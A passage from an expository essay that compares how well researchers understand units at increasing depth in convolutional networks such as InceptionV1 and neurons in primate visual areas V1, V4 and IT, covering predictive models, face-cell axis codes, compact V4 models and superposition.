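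Of the four kinds of understanding, understanding of mechanism declines most clearly with depth. Researchers have read the first layer's filters directly and rebuilt a curve circuit across five layers, but beyond that they have explained only isolated steps. This is partly because they have worked most on the early layers, and partly because each extra layer adds a step to any explanation that starts from the pixels.

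### What later layers do with a unit

Even in early layers, an accurate description of what a unit responds to can give the wrong idea of how the network uses it. Mixed3a has units that respond to triangles, and the OpenAI group could see how the network assembles the triangles from lines. But later layers often use these units just to detect several edges at once, or combine them with other units to detect convex boundaries.

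Deleting a unit gives more direct evidence of its use. Olah reports that removing a detector of right-facing heads and necks made InceptionV1 misclassify animals that face right. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) describe similar experiments with sparse autoencoder features in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*. They find photographs that suggest what a feature means, then change the feature's strength to see how the network's output changes. They tested vision transformers, but the method works on any layer whose activity a researcher can edit.

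Following the weights to see how a feature is used is harder in the middle of the network. InceptionV1 detects cars in layer mixed4c, then spreads the car feature across several units in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. A researcher who follows the car detector's output therefore has to work out what each of those units does with information about cars.

The route is much shorter at the end. InceptionV1 averages each mixed5b unit's activation over all positions and then computes a score for every label with one weighted sum:

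scoreₖ = bₖ + Σ wₖⱼ āⱼ,

where āⱼ is the average activation of unit j and wₖⱼ is its weight for label k. If a unit has an average activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 for "beagle", it adds exactly 1 to the beagle score. This holds even if nobody can say what the unit detects. Use, then, does not decline steadily with depth. It is hardest to trace where many layers remain between a unit and the output, and simplest in mixed5b, the layer whose units are among the hardest to describe.

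## How understanding changes with depth in the visual cortex

Researchers can read the weights of any unit in mixed5b, but for a neuron in V4 or IT they usually have only its responses to a set of images. Most of what they know about these areas therefore consists of descriptions and predictions. Predictions are easier to compare across areas because they can be scored.

### Why one filter is not enough

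A linear-nonlinear model, which has only one filter, explains about 16% of the explainable variance in macaque V1. Cowley, Stan and colleagues note in a 2023 preprint, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, that such models fail in V4 and IT.

A screen divided into nine squares shows why. Suppose a neuron responds to a bright dot in any one square, but not to a blank screen or to a bright patch covering all nine. For the model to respond more to every dot than to the blank screen, all nine weights must be positive. But the model adds up all nine weights when it is shown the patch, so it responds more to the patch than to any dot, and no choice of weights can reproduce the neuron's responses.

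Any neuron that tolerates changes in position but remains selective for shape poses the same problem, and IT neurons also tolerate changes in size and pose. Complex cells in V1 pose a milder version of the problem, which the energy model handles with a second filter. Pasupathy and Connor's curvature function allows for some tolerance in V4 but does not work directly on photographs.

### Predicting IT with a network trained on objects

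In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) looked for networks that recognise objects well instead of trying to guess a formula for neurons' responses. They then tested whether those networks could also predict the responses.

They recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while two macaques viewed 5,760 images. Each image showed a computer-generated object, such as a chair or a face, on an unrelated background, and the objects varied widely in position, size and pose. For each site, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of a network layer's outputs,

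r̂ = b + Σ wₖ fₖ,

where fₖ is the output of unit k. They fitted the weights wₖ on some of the images and tested the predictions on others, without changing the network itself.

One study began with thousands of small networks that had random filter weights and differed in settings such as the number of layers. Networks that classified objects better also tended to better predict the responses of neurons in inferior temporal cortex (IT). The correlation was 0.55 among networks chosen at random and 0.78 among networks found by a search for good classifiers. The best classifiers predicted IT responses as well as networks that the researchers had selected for predicting them.

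Yamins and colleagues then built a stronger network with four layers and optimised it on a separate set of objects. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Its third layer predicted V4 best and explained 51.7% of the explainable variance there, compared with 34.1% for a model of V2 that combines Gabor filters. HMAX, an older hierarchical model intended for higher areas, predicted IT no better than the V2 model.

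Object category alone doesn't account for the network's success in predicting IT, even though many IT neurons prefer certain categories. An idealised model given the category of every object predicted IT better than chance but clearly worse than the network did, and it explained almost nothing in V4.

Earlier researchers had looked for the shapes that V4 and IT neurons prefer, hoping to predict responses from them. Yamins and colleagues predicted about half of the explainable variance in these neurons' responses without specifying a preferred shape for any neuron.

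### Which scores can be compared

The table compares these results with those for V1. For V1, the simpler model is a bank of Gabor filters with energy-model units. For V4 it is the V2 model, and for IT it is the best earlier model.

| Area | Simpler model | Network | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 45% | 52% | Cadena and colleagues |
| V4 | 34% | 52% | Yamins and colleagues |
| IT | About 25% | 49% | Yamins and colleagues |

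The simpler models get worse with depth, while the networks' scores hardly change. The V4 and IT rows are comparable because they come from the same experiment, and their network scores differ by three points, which is about as large as the margins of error. The V1 row comes from other animals, other images and a different selection of neurons, so the networks' identical 52% scores in V1 and V4 could easily be a coincidence.

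The preprint by Cowley and colleagues shows how much such details matter. ResNet-50 is a much better classifier than the 2014 network, but it reached only 45% on their V4 recordings. The researchers showed their monkeys ordinary photographs from Flickr instead of computer-generated objects, and corrected for noise differently.

The correction for noise alone can change a score greatly. A common method divides the model's score by the squared correlation between two halves of the repeated trials. Cowley and colleagues warn that this makes scores too high. Suppose that the image contributes a variance of 1 to a neuron's average response and noise contributes 0.25. A perfect model then explains 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance. Each half of the trials has twice the noise variance, 0.5, so the halves correlate at 1/1.5, or 0.67, which is 0.44 when squared. The perfect model's corrected score is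 0.80/0.44, or 180%. A model that captures only half of the image-driven variance scores 90%.

Some studies report correlations instead of explained variance. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* gives noise-corrected correlations of 0.95 for V4 and 0.88 for IT, which correspond to 90% and 77% of the variance, still far above the figures in the table. The recordings and the fitting procedure also differ, so the gap does not measure how much models of IT have improved since 2014. The ranking of models within a single study is more trustworthy than their scores.

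### What IT neurons respond to

The terms that describe V1 apply less and less to later areas of the ventral stream. In *Prune and distill*, Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues cite recordings in which the share of neurons tuned to one orientation falls from V1 through V4 to IT, while the share tuned to two orientations, as in a corner, rises. They measured something similar in VGG-16, where the average unit's information about orientation peaks in the fifth convolutional layer and then drops sharply. Cadena and colleagues found the best match to V1 in the same layer of the closely related VGG-19.

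*Inferotemporal Cortex and Object Vision* (Tanaka, 1996) summarises an influential account of IT. Cells in TE, the front part of IT, respond to features more complex than an edge but simpler than a whole object. Cells in the same column, which runs inwards from the surface of the cortex, prefer similar but not identical features. Neighbouring columns overlap, so the preferred feature seems to change gradually across the surface.

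Tanaka's group found these features by simplifying pictures of objects until the response dropped, so they could find only features that their pictures contained. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) removed this restriction in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*. Their method, which *XDream* describes in detail, starts with random lists of numbers. A generator, which is a network trained to produce images, turns each list into a picture. A monkey views the pictures while an electrode records the neuron. An algorithm then keeps the lists that caused the strongest responses and mixes and alters them to produce the next generation of pictures. Because the search uses the neuron's recorded responses, it doesn't need a digital twin.

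The pictures that evolved for IT neurons combined shapes, colours and textures. Some resembled animals or people the monkeys knew, but others matched no category anyone could name. A researcher can therefore have a picture of what excites an IT neuron without being able to describe it in words.

The generator also affects the result. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) ran two searches at once for each recording site. One used a generator that produced texture-like images without coherent objects, and the other used a generator that produced realistic pictures of objects. A search counted as successful if the firing rate rose significantly.

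| Area | Successful searches with textures | Successful searches with objects |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

In posterior IT, the two generators succeeded equally often, and the final images for a site usually looked quite different overall. For one site, the texture search led to a brown curved surface, and the object search led to a bird with a similar curve in its neck. Wang and Ponce conclude that such sites respond to local features that objects and textures share, not to whole objects.

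The sites might instead respond to several unrelated things, like polysemantic units. To test this, Wang and Ponce mapped which parts of the images best accounted for each site's responses. The maps from the two searches had a median correlation of 0.13 for the same site and almost zero for different sites. This favours shared features, but 0.13 is low, and they accept that some sites may combine unrelated preferences. Some electrodes also recorded several neurons at once, which could make a site look polysemantic even if none of its neurons were.

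Researchers have had more success describing IT region by region. Bao, She and colleagues (2020) noted in *A map of object space in primate inferotemporal cortex* that large parts of IT had no known specialisation. They ran pictures of objects through AlexNet and found the two directions along which activity in a late layer varied most. One runs roughly from stubby to spiky shapes and the other from inanimate to animate objects. IT contains four networks of patches, one for each combination of shape and animacy. The known face patches belong to the stubby and animate network, and the body patches to the spiky and animate one.

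Two dimensions give only a coarse map. *High-dimensional topographic organization of visual features in the primate temporal lobe* uses 25 dimensions and finds stripes of cortex that respond more strongly to animals, with gaps between them that the four networks do not explain.

### Faces as points in a space

Face patches are small regions of IT, visible in brain scans, where many neurons respond more to faces than to other objects. They contain the deepest neurons for which anyone has a short mathematical description. In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Chang and Tsao (2017) treated each face as a point in a high-dimensional space and found that a face cell's response depends on the face's position along one direction.

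*Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing* describes how to construct such a space with 50 dimensions. Half of them describe shape, meaning the positions of landmarks on the face. The other half describe appearance, meaning what the face looks like after a program has moved its landmarks to their average positions. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* gives the formula for a cell's response:

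r = c · f + c₀.

Here f is the list of a face's features, c is the cell's preferred direction, or axis, and c₀ is a constant.

With just two features, nose width and eye size, each measured relative to the average face, a cell might have c = (0.6, 0.8) and c₀ = 0. A face at (1, 0.5) gives a response of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. A face at (1.8, −0.1) has a much wider nose and smaller eyes, but also gives 1.08 − 0.08 = 1. Chang and Tsao tested the code by constructing faces that looked drastically different but should excite a given cell equally according to the formula. The cells did respond equally.

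The formula is a weighted sum, like the linear part of a simple cell's model, but of facial features instead of pixels. It describes and predicts the response concisely, but it doesn't explain how the brain gets from pixels to those features, which is the difficult part of the mechanism.

Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary on the study, rejected the claim that it had "cracked the code" for recognising faces. They pointed out that researchers had long proposed that many neurons jointly represent a face, and they called the supposed rival theory, that a single neuron represents each face, a straw man. Their objection concerns the study's novelty and its implications for recognition more than how well the formula fits.

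### Whether face cells have their own code

The axis code leaves open whether the features are specific to faces. Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) argued in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific* that they are not. They analysed how sites in and around the face patches responded to hundreds of objects. A site's responses to objects other than faces predicted how strongly it preferred faces. Networks trained on general objects accounted for this relationship better than colour, simple shape properties or networks trained on faces. In this view, a face cell responds to general visual features that happen to be strong in faces.

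If that is right, a cell should have the same axis whether experimenters measure it with faces or with other objects. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* by showing macaques 1,525 faces and 1,392 objects and describing every image with 60 features from AlexNet. A cell's object axis had almost no relation to its face axis. The object axes mostly pointed towards the region of the feature space that contains faces, while the face axes pointed in many directions.

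Measuring the axes in 20-millisecond windows gave a different result. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, a cell's face axis was similar to its object axis. Around 100 milliseconds, the face axis changed abruptly, and 62% of the cells in one face patch clearly reversed their preference along the two main dimensions of the space. The cells also became sensitive to finer differences between faces. None of this happened when the monkeys saw other objects. Shi and colleagues conclude that face cells first use a general code to detect a face and then a face-specific code to tell faces apart.

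The strongest part of the evidence is that the face axis changes during the response to a single image. A fixed but nonlinear preference could also produce different axes for faces and objects, but it could not explain this change. The result partly supports both sides of the dispute, because the general code describes the early response and the face-specific code describes the later one. Any single description of a face cell is also limited, because an average over the whole response mixes two different preferences.

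### A small model for each V4 neuron

Network-based models predict the responses of V4 neurons but don't explain them, because the models have too many parameters for anyone to follow. In *Interpretable modeling of neurons in cortical area V4*, Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2020) tried to make these models readable by compressing the network. Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, compressing a 60-million-parameter model 5,000-fold. The detailed figures that follow come from their 2023 preprint, which reports the same model size and compression.

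The researchers recorded from V4 in three macaques, with about 50 neurons and 2,000 images in a typical session. The experiment ran in a closed loop: after each session, they retrained a group of networks on all the data recorded so far and used each network to predict responses to 500,000 new photographs. The next session included the photographs for which the predictions differed most, because the real responses to them would be the most informative. The researchers also used "gaudy" images, in which every colour value is at its minimum or maximum.

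The final large model passes an image through the early and middle layers of ResNet-50, feeds the result to the group of networks and averages their predictions. Its median noise-corrected explained variance (R²) was 0.60, compared with 0.45 for a weighted sum of ResNet-50's outputs. The improvement came from the extra layers and data, the averaging and the choice of images.

Cowley and colleagues shrank this model by distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. A small network trained directly on the recordings reached an R² of only 0.11, because it had too few examples and fitted their noise. The large model predicted responses to 12 million photographs, which gave the small network enough examples to learn from. The researchers then pruned the small network by repeatedly removing the filters that mattered least and retraining the rest, until its performance fell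 5% below the large model's.

Each neuron had its own model, with a median of 164 filters and roughly 12,000 parameters. These models were 5,000 times smaller than the original, but their median R² was 0.55, only 0.05 lower.

The researchers also tested the small models in new recording sessions. The photographs that a model ranked highest for its neuron drove the real neuron about 2.4 times as strongly as random photographs did, and synthesized images drove it about 2.5 times as strongly. The models had predicted a clear advantage for the synthesized images, so they overestimated the effect of unnatural images. The researchers then altered photographs slightly, leaving them looking almost the same. Changes designed to excite a neuron raised its response by 84% on average, and changes designed to suppress it lowered the response by 33%.

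### Shared filters and the consolidation step

The small models have five convolutional layers, and pruning left many filters in the first three but few in the last two. Cowley and colleagues call the sharp drop between the third and fourth layers the consolidation step. Models of different neurons are similar in the early layers and differ in the later ones. This suggests that V4 neurons use a common set of simple features and have different preferences because they combine those features differently.

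To test this, the researchers trained a single model in which all the neurons share the first three layers. Ten filters per shared layer were enough to outperform ResNet-50, and the benefit of adding more began to level off at around 50. The model did worse with random filters in those layers, so the shared features can't be arbitrary.

The model of one neuron, which responds most strongly to a few small dots, shows how consolidation can work. Recordings confirmed that V4 contains neurons with similar preferences. The model has no filter with a bright centre and a dark surround, which would be the obvious way to detect a dot. Deleting one particular filter in the fourth layer abolished the model's preference for small dots, while deleting any single filter in the third layer did not. When the researchers deleted third-layer filters one after another, always choosing the one that mattered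 least, they could remove 40 of the 54 before the preference for size weakened much.

Among the filters that remained, the six most important explain most of the behaviour. Four respond to the curved corners of a dot, one for each corner. Each produces its output slightly to one side of its corner, so for a small dot, all four outputs land in the same place and add up. For a large dot, the corners are too far apart and the outputs land in different places. The other two filters have negative outputs for long edges, which only the large dot has.

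A simplified version with made-up values adds the signals at the best position, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU.

| Dot | Corner signals | Long-edge signal | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Small | 4 × 1 = 4 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Large | 1 × 1 = 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A tiny dot excites the corner filters too weakly, and a large one fails on both counts. The model can also handle the nine squares, which the single filter could not, because it detects corners and edges before it adds anything up. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 combine positive and negative weights in a similar way.

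### Candidate mechanisms

Cowley and colleagues know every weight in their model's dot detector, but nobody has traced the inputs of a real dot-preferring V4 neuron to see whether they include corner detectors that excite it and edge detectors that inhibit it. In *Small Models, Big Insights into Vision*, Sara Pecchia's article for Carnegie Mellon University, Cowley's co-author Matt Smith describes the models as a way to develop hypotheses for the laboratory. In the preprint, the researchers suggest tests such as tracing connections and switching selected neurons on or off. They also predict that a single V1 or V2 neuron contributes, directly or through others, to many V4 neurons with different preferences.

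Some details of the small models are probably wrong, because different circuits can produce the same responses and the researchers chose a design with five layers, small filters and no feedback. They checked that their pruning method did not create the consolidation step, but another design might put it elsewhere or spread it out. The small models leave about 45% of the repeatable variation in responses unexplained. The hand-written curve circuit had some of the same weaknesses, but researchers could compare it with InceptionV1's real weights.

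The published paper also reports strong compression for V1 and IT. The V1 result fits Du's claim in *Towards a simplified model of primary visual cortex* that two convolutional layers are enough to model the neurons of both mice and monkeys. The IT result is more surprising, since one might expect neurons so far from the retina to need large models. These results challenge the assumption that models of deep neurons have to be too big to interpret. But compression alone doesn't show that a model is good, because a small model can match a large one that is itself mediocre.

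### Better classifiers that fit IT worse

Yamins and colleagues' results suggested that networks would become better models of IT as they became better at classifying images. This held for some years, but *Performance-Optimized Deep Neural Networks Are Evolving into Worse Models of Inferotemporal Visual Cortex* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite trend among newer networks. In three experiments, networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet predicted IT responses less well. Recordings also showed which parts of a photograph drive IT neurons. The networks relied on different parts, and the mismatch grew with accuracy. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reported that the match to primate vision had levelled off on three benchmarks and in some cases declined.

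In 2023 Linsley and colleagues trained some networks to rely on the parts of images that people find important, and those networks became more accurate without losing their fit to IT. They therefore do not conclude that networks are the wrong kind of model. The size of the decline is in dispute. Gokce and Schrimpf trained and compared over 600 models for *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024). They found that the match to neurons levels off as models grow, while the match to behaviour keeps improving.

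The weighted sum used to predict a neuron's responses from a network's features may be part of the problem. Cowley and colleagues predicted V4 responses better partly by adding nonlinear layers on top of ResNet-50, so its features contained relevant information that a weighted sum could not extract. A newer classifier might score lower in IT for the same reason. Its features would then still be useful for predicting IT responses, but this would not support the claim that its late layers resemble IT.

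Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested networks in another way in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started with noise and adjusted it until the activity it produced at a chosen stage of a network matched the activity produced by a natural image. Later stages then respond to the two images in nearly the same way. When the researchers matched a late stage, people often could not recognise the synthesized image, so the network is insensitive to differences that people depend on.

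Changes to training, including training on deliberately perturbed images, made the synthesized images easier for people to recognise but did not close the gap. Other networks often failed to recognise them too, which suggests that some of what each network ignores is specific to that network, not required by the task. How recognisable a network's images were had little to do with its score on standard brain benchmarks, so a good score on photographs doesn't guarantee that a network and the brain ignore the same things. Defenders of network models can point out that the synthesized images are very unlike photographs and that Feather and colleagues tested people's recognition, not IT neurons.

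### Description, prediction, mechanism and use in the cortex

In convolutional networks, understanding of mechanism declines with depth more clearly than other kinds of understanding do. In the cortex, it is already limited in V1, where experiments support only parts of Hubel and Wiesel's wiring scheme. Nobody has checked the candidate circuits for V4 against real connections. For IT, the axis code takes features as given and doesn't explain how they arise.

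Descriptions of what neurons respond to get worse with depth, but unevenly. They are short and precise for simple cells, fragmentary in V2, and fairly compact for V4 neurons tested with simple shapes. In IT, they are precise for faces, at least at a given moment in the response, and poor for many other neurons, whose preferred images have no name. Prediction of neurons' responses declines much less with depth, provided researchers use networks instead of simple formulas. Yamins and colleagues' network explained nearly the same share of the variance in V4 and IT. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports a weaker fit in IT, at about 77% of the variance compared with 90% in V4.

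The evidence on use is in some ways better for IT than for earlier areas. Yamins and colleagues trained simple classifiers to name an object's category from recorded activity. Classifiers using IT activity were about as accurate as people even when position, size and pose varied widely, while those using V4 activity matched people only when the variation was small. This shows that the information is easy to read from IT, though not that the brain reads it that way. Shi and colleagues cite more direct evidence from experiments in which electrically stimulating face patches distorted the appearance of faces but not of other objects.

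*Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compares 23 networks trained on different visual tasks. Networks trained to classify what an image shows predicted V4 responses best, while the choice of task mattered less in V1. The study concludes that V4 mainly serves this kind of recognition. But V4 sends signals to several parts of the brain, and a network's prediction score can't show which of them use a given neuron's output, or for what.

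## Why understanding gets harder with depth

Understanding may get harder with depth for four reasons, in both networks and the cortex. There are more images than anyone can test, each layer adds steps to an explanation, units may store several features at once, and researchers have little theory of what to look for beyond edges. Each of these affects some kinds of understanding more than others.

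### Too many images to test

Suppose an experimenter varies four properties of an image, such as orientation, stripe width, position and contrast, and tries eight values of each. Testing every combination takes 8⁴, or 4,096, images. Showing each image four times to average out the noise, at half a second per showing, takes a little over two hours, or about one recording session. Six properties would require 8⁶, or 262,144, images, which would take 64 such sessions.

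Experimenters explore only a few dimensions at a time, and a neuron can behave unexpectedly along the others. DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, describe two cases. A neuron may be insensitive to a property, so a whole range of images excites it equally. Or an image may produce the strongest response along one dimension and the weakest along another, so an experimenter who varies only the first will mistake it for the neuron's preferred stimulus.

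Finding the images that drive a neuron should get harder with depth. A Gabor function describes most simple cells with eight numbers, and many gratings excite such a cell at least weakly, so a search can start from a weak response and improve on it. The shapes that drive IT neurons take far more numbers to specify, and most possible shapes have no effect. This mainly makes it harder to describe what a neuron responds to. It also limits prediction, because a model fitted to a few thousand images may fail on images unlike them.

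Searches that adapt to the neuron's responses help a lot. DiMattina and Zhang describe how Connor and colleagues used genetic algorithms to evolve two-dimensional shapes for V4 neurons and three-dimensional ones for IT neurons. Repeated runs on the same neuron gave consistent results, and the evolved shapes were varied enough to fit models that predicted responses to other shapes. But such a search can't rule out the existence of a better image.

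Recording from more neurons at once doesn't solve the problem either. Each neuron has its own best image, and *Reliable, Fast and Stable Contrast Response Function Estimation* notes that optimising an image for every neuron in a large population would take an enormous amount of time.

DiMattina and Zhang describe a theorem that narrows the search for a neuron's best image. It applies to layered networks in which each unit's output rises with its input. If the layers leading to the neuron never get wider, and the weights between them are not degenerate, the best image must lie on the boundary of the permitted images, for example at the highest permitted contrast. The boundary has only one dimension fewer than the full space, which limits the time saved.

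The problem is much smaller in a network. Researchers can run InceptionV1 on millions of images, and feature visualization can synthesize an image without trying every combination. But even millions of photographs are a tiny sample of possible images, and the synthesized image may be only a local peak.

### Ten thousand paths to the image

If every unit takes input from ten units in the layer below, a unit in the fourth layer has 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 paths to the pixels. Each path contributes its pixel's value multiplied by the four weights along the way.

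ReLU makes these paths hard to interpret because a unit whose output is zero blocks every path through it, and which units those are depends on the image. Each of the 10,000 paths passes through three intermediate units. If each unit is active for half of all images, independently of the others, about 1,250 of the paths, or one in eight, are open for a given image, and a different image opens a different set. Without ReLU, all the contributions from one pixel would add up to a single weight, so the four layers would collapse into one filter, as easy to read as a filter in conv2d0.

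A unit that looks at just two neighbouring pixels, with brightness x and y, shows the effect:

output = max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x).

A unit that computes the absolute difference between two pixel values, x and y, can have four paths to the image, with two open at a time. When x is larger, the unit outputs x − y, and when y is larger, it outputs y − x. It therefore has two filters with opposite signs and detects an edge of either polarity. Both filters, and the rule for switching between them, are easy to read. But a unit with hundreds of others beneath it can have far too many filters to list.

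If composition is a major cause, the mechanism of a unit should get harder to understand with depth, even when researchers know all the weights. A single step from one layer to the next should get no harder to understand, which fits the car detector in mixed4c, whose inputs from wheel and window detectors make sense. How later layers use a unit should get easier to understand with depth, because fewer layers remain and the unit has fewer paths to the output. This fits mixed5b, where researchers can easily calculate what a unit adds to the score for each label.

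Counting paths exaggerates the difficulty when units share their inputs. If no inputs are shared, the example has 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,110 connections to explain. If each of the three lower layers has only ten units, each feeding every unit in the next layer up, there are 10 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 310 connections. There are still 10,000 paths, but a researcher can explain each intermediate unit once and reuse the explanation.

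Sharing helps only if the intermediate units have short descriptions that hold for most images. For example, the description "a line rising to the right" is good enough to explain a curve detector without going back to the pixels. Small errors in such descriptions can also build up. If each layer's description captured 90% of what mattered and these fractions multiplied, four layers would leave 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Something like this may have happened in the hand-written curve circuit, which worked well on drawn curves but poorly with colour and texture.

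Like convolutional networks, the visual cortex probably usefully shares early filters between neurons. Cowley and colleagues' compact models of different V4 neurons worked well with the same early filters, which is evidence against the view that these neurons are too complex to explain. But the models may not match the cortex's real wiring, and feedback connections would add loops to the paths from the image to a neuron.

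### Three features in two units

The smallest case that shows how superposition works has two units and three features. Each feature is a direction in the plane of the two units' activity, and the directions are 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The layer's activity is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. A later unit reads out a feature by taking the dot product of the activity and that feature's direction, then applying ReLU.

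| Active features | Activity of the two units | Readouts for features 1, 2 and 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, with 2 at half strength | (0.75, 0.43) | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, ReLU removes the spurious negative readouts and the feature is recovered exactly. When two equally strong features are active, each appears at half its true strength. If one is weaker than the other, it can disappear, and three equally strong features produce the same readouts as no active features.

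Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the three features occur together. If each is present in 10% of images, independently of the others, 24.3% of images contain exactly one and 2.8% contain two or more. The readout is therefore perfect in about 90% of the images that contain any feature. If each is present in half of all images, that share falls to 43%.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn such arrangements by themselves. Their network squeezes a list of feature strengths x into a smaller number of dimensions and tries to rebuild it:

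x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, Wᵀ reads the features back out, and b is a list of constants. Training minimises the squared errors, weighted by each feature's importance. Storing an extra feature reduces the error on that feature but interferes with the others. Without the ReLU, the readouts of −0.5 would count as errors, and the model never stores more features than it has dimensions.

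Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature produces a false readout of 0.31 for each neighbour. ReLU doesn't remove this, but the network can cancel it by learning a negative constant.

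The switch from one arrangement to another seems abrupt. With two features and one dimension, a network can drop one feature or store the two as opposites, and the better choice changes suddenly as the features become rarer or their relative importance changes. A layer in superposition may still lack some features, and no tool could find those features in that layer. Using the same kind of model, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes full representation from a partial phase, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions but drops others.

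### Does superposition increase with depth?

The toy models suggest that superposition should be common where useful features are numerous and rare. Dog breeds appear in photographs less often than edges do, so one would expect more superposition in later layers. InceptionV1 fits this expectation only loosely. Units with several unrelated preferences become noticeable in mixed4d, but Gorton found one as early as conv2d1. In a preliminary experiment, Gorton also found that most features in mixed5b were spread across the layer's parallel branches, while mixed4e looked more like mixed3b. Elhage and colleagues, who built the toy models, thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

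Superposition makes single units harder to describe. It also makes mechanisms harder to work out, because the weights between units become ambiguous. Prediction can still work, since a weighted sum over many units can pick out a feature's direction.

Measuring superposition in a real network is difficult because nobody has a list of its features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the features of a sparse autoencoder instead, so its measurements depend on how well the autoencoder has found the real ones. A unit that responds to several things is only weak evidence of superposition. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) cites work showing that units can become polysemantic incidentally, even when the network has room to represent each feature separately. As its title indicates, automated interpretability scores can be as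 high for an untrained transformer as for a trained one.

### Mixed selectivity in the cortex

Neuroscientists use the term mixed selectivity for neurons that respond to several variables. Rigotti and colleagues (2013) analysed such neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, while monkeys performed a memory task. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains that a population's activity has more dimensions when its neurons respond to nonlinear mixtures of conditions than when each responds to one condition or to a linear mixture.

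Suppose that one neuron signals feature a and another signals feature b, each with a 0 or a 1. A later neuron that takes a weighted sum of the two cannot pick out the cases in which exactly one feature is present. Its totals for "both" and "neither" always add up to the same number as its totals for "only a" and "only b", so at least one of the first two must be high if both of the others are. Adding an input neuron that signals a + b doesn't help, because it provides no new dimension. But an input neuron that fires only when both features are present signals the product ab, and

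a + b − 2ab

is 1 when exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise.

Mixed selectivity and superposition both produce neurons that are hard to label, but they solve nearly opposite problems. Superposition fits many features into fewer units, which linear mixtures can do. The neurons that Rigotti and colleagues described spread a few variables over more dimensions, which requires nonlinear mixtures. A neuron with mixed preferences is therefore not necessarily an example of superposition.

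The evidence also comes mainly from outside the ventral stream. In *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2022) found more nonlinear mixing in prefrontal than in parietal cortex. The amount of mixing can also change with experience. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that the dimensionality of activity across 376 neurons in two macaques fell as the animals learned to combine a colour and a shape to predict a reward. In their review *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, Kaufman, Benna and colleagues acknowledge that it remains unclear how best to design experiments that test for mixed selectivity.

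### Looking for superposition in recordings

If the visual cortex uses superposition, some combinations of neurons should be easier to interpret than single neurons. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues tested this on published recordings, including 449 sites in macaque IT and 159 neurons in one face patch, in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023). They grouped images that produced similar activity across all the neurons, and treated each group as a direction. They then used a program to score how similar the images that most excited each neuron or direction were to one another. The directions scored higher than the neurons in both datasets, and in brain scans of people.

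But clustering may itself make directions look easier to interpret than single neurons. Images that produce similar activity in hundreds of neurons are likely to look similar whether or not the neurons use superposition. Klindt and colleagues found the same advantage for directions in untrained networks, which have not learned a compressed code. The result shows that populations are easier to interpret than single neurons, but superposition is only one possible reason.

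Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) show in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* that superposition can make two systems look less alike than they are. In their derivation, one system has a separate unit for each feature, and each unit in the other mixes n features equally. The best-matching pairs of units correlate at only 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features, even though both systems represent the same features.

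Longon and colleagues trained pairs of toy networks on the same 64 features from different random starting weights. Almost every unit's mixture of the features that both networks had learned correlated below 0.5 with its best match in the other network. Replacing the units with sparse autoencoder features greatly improved the match for networks of 16 and 32 units but worsened it for networks of 8 units, perhaps because those had few features in common.

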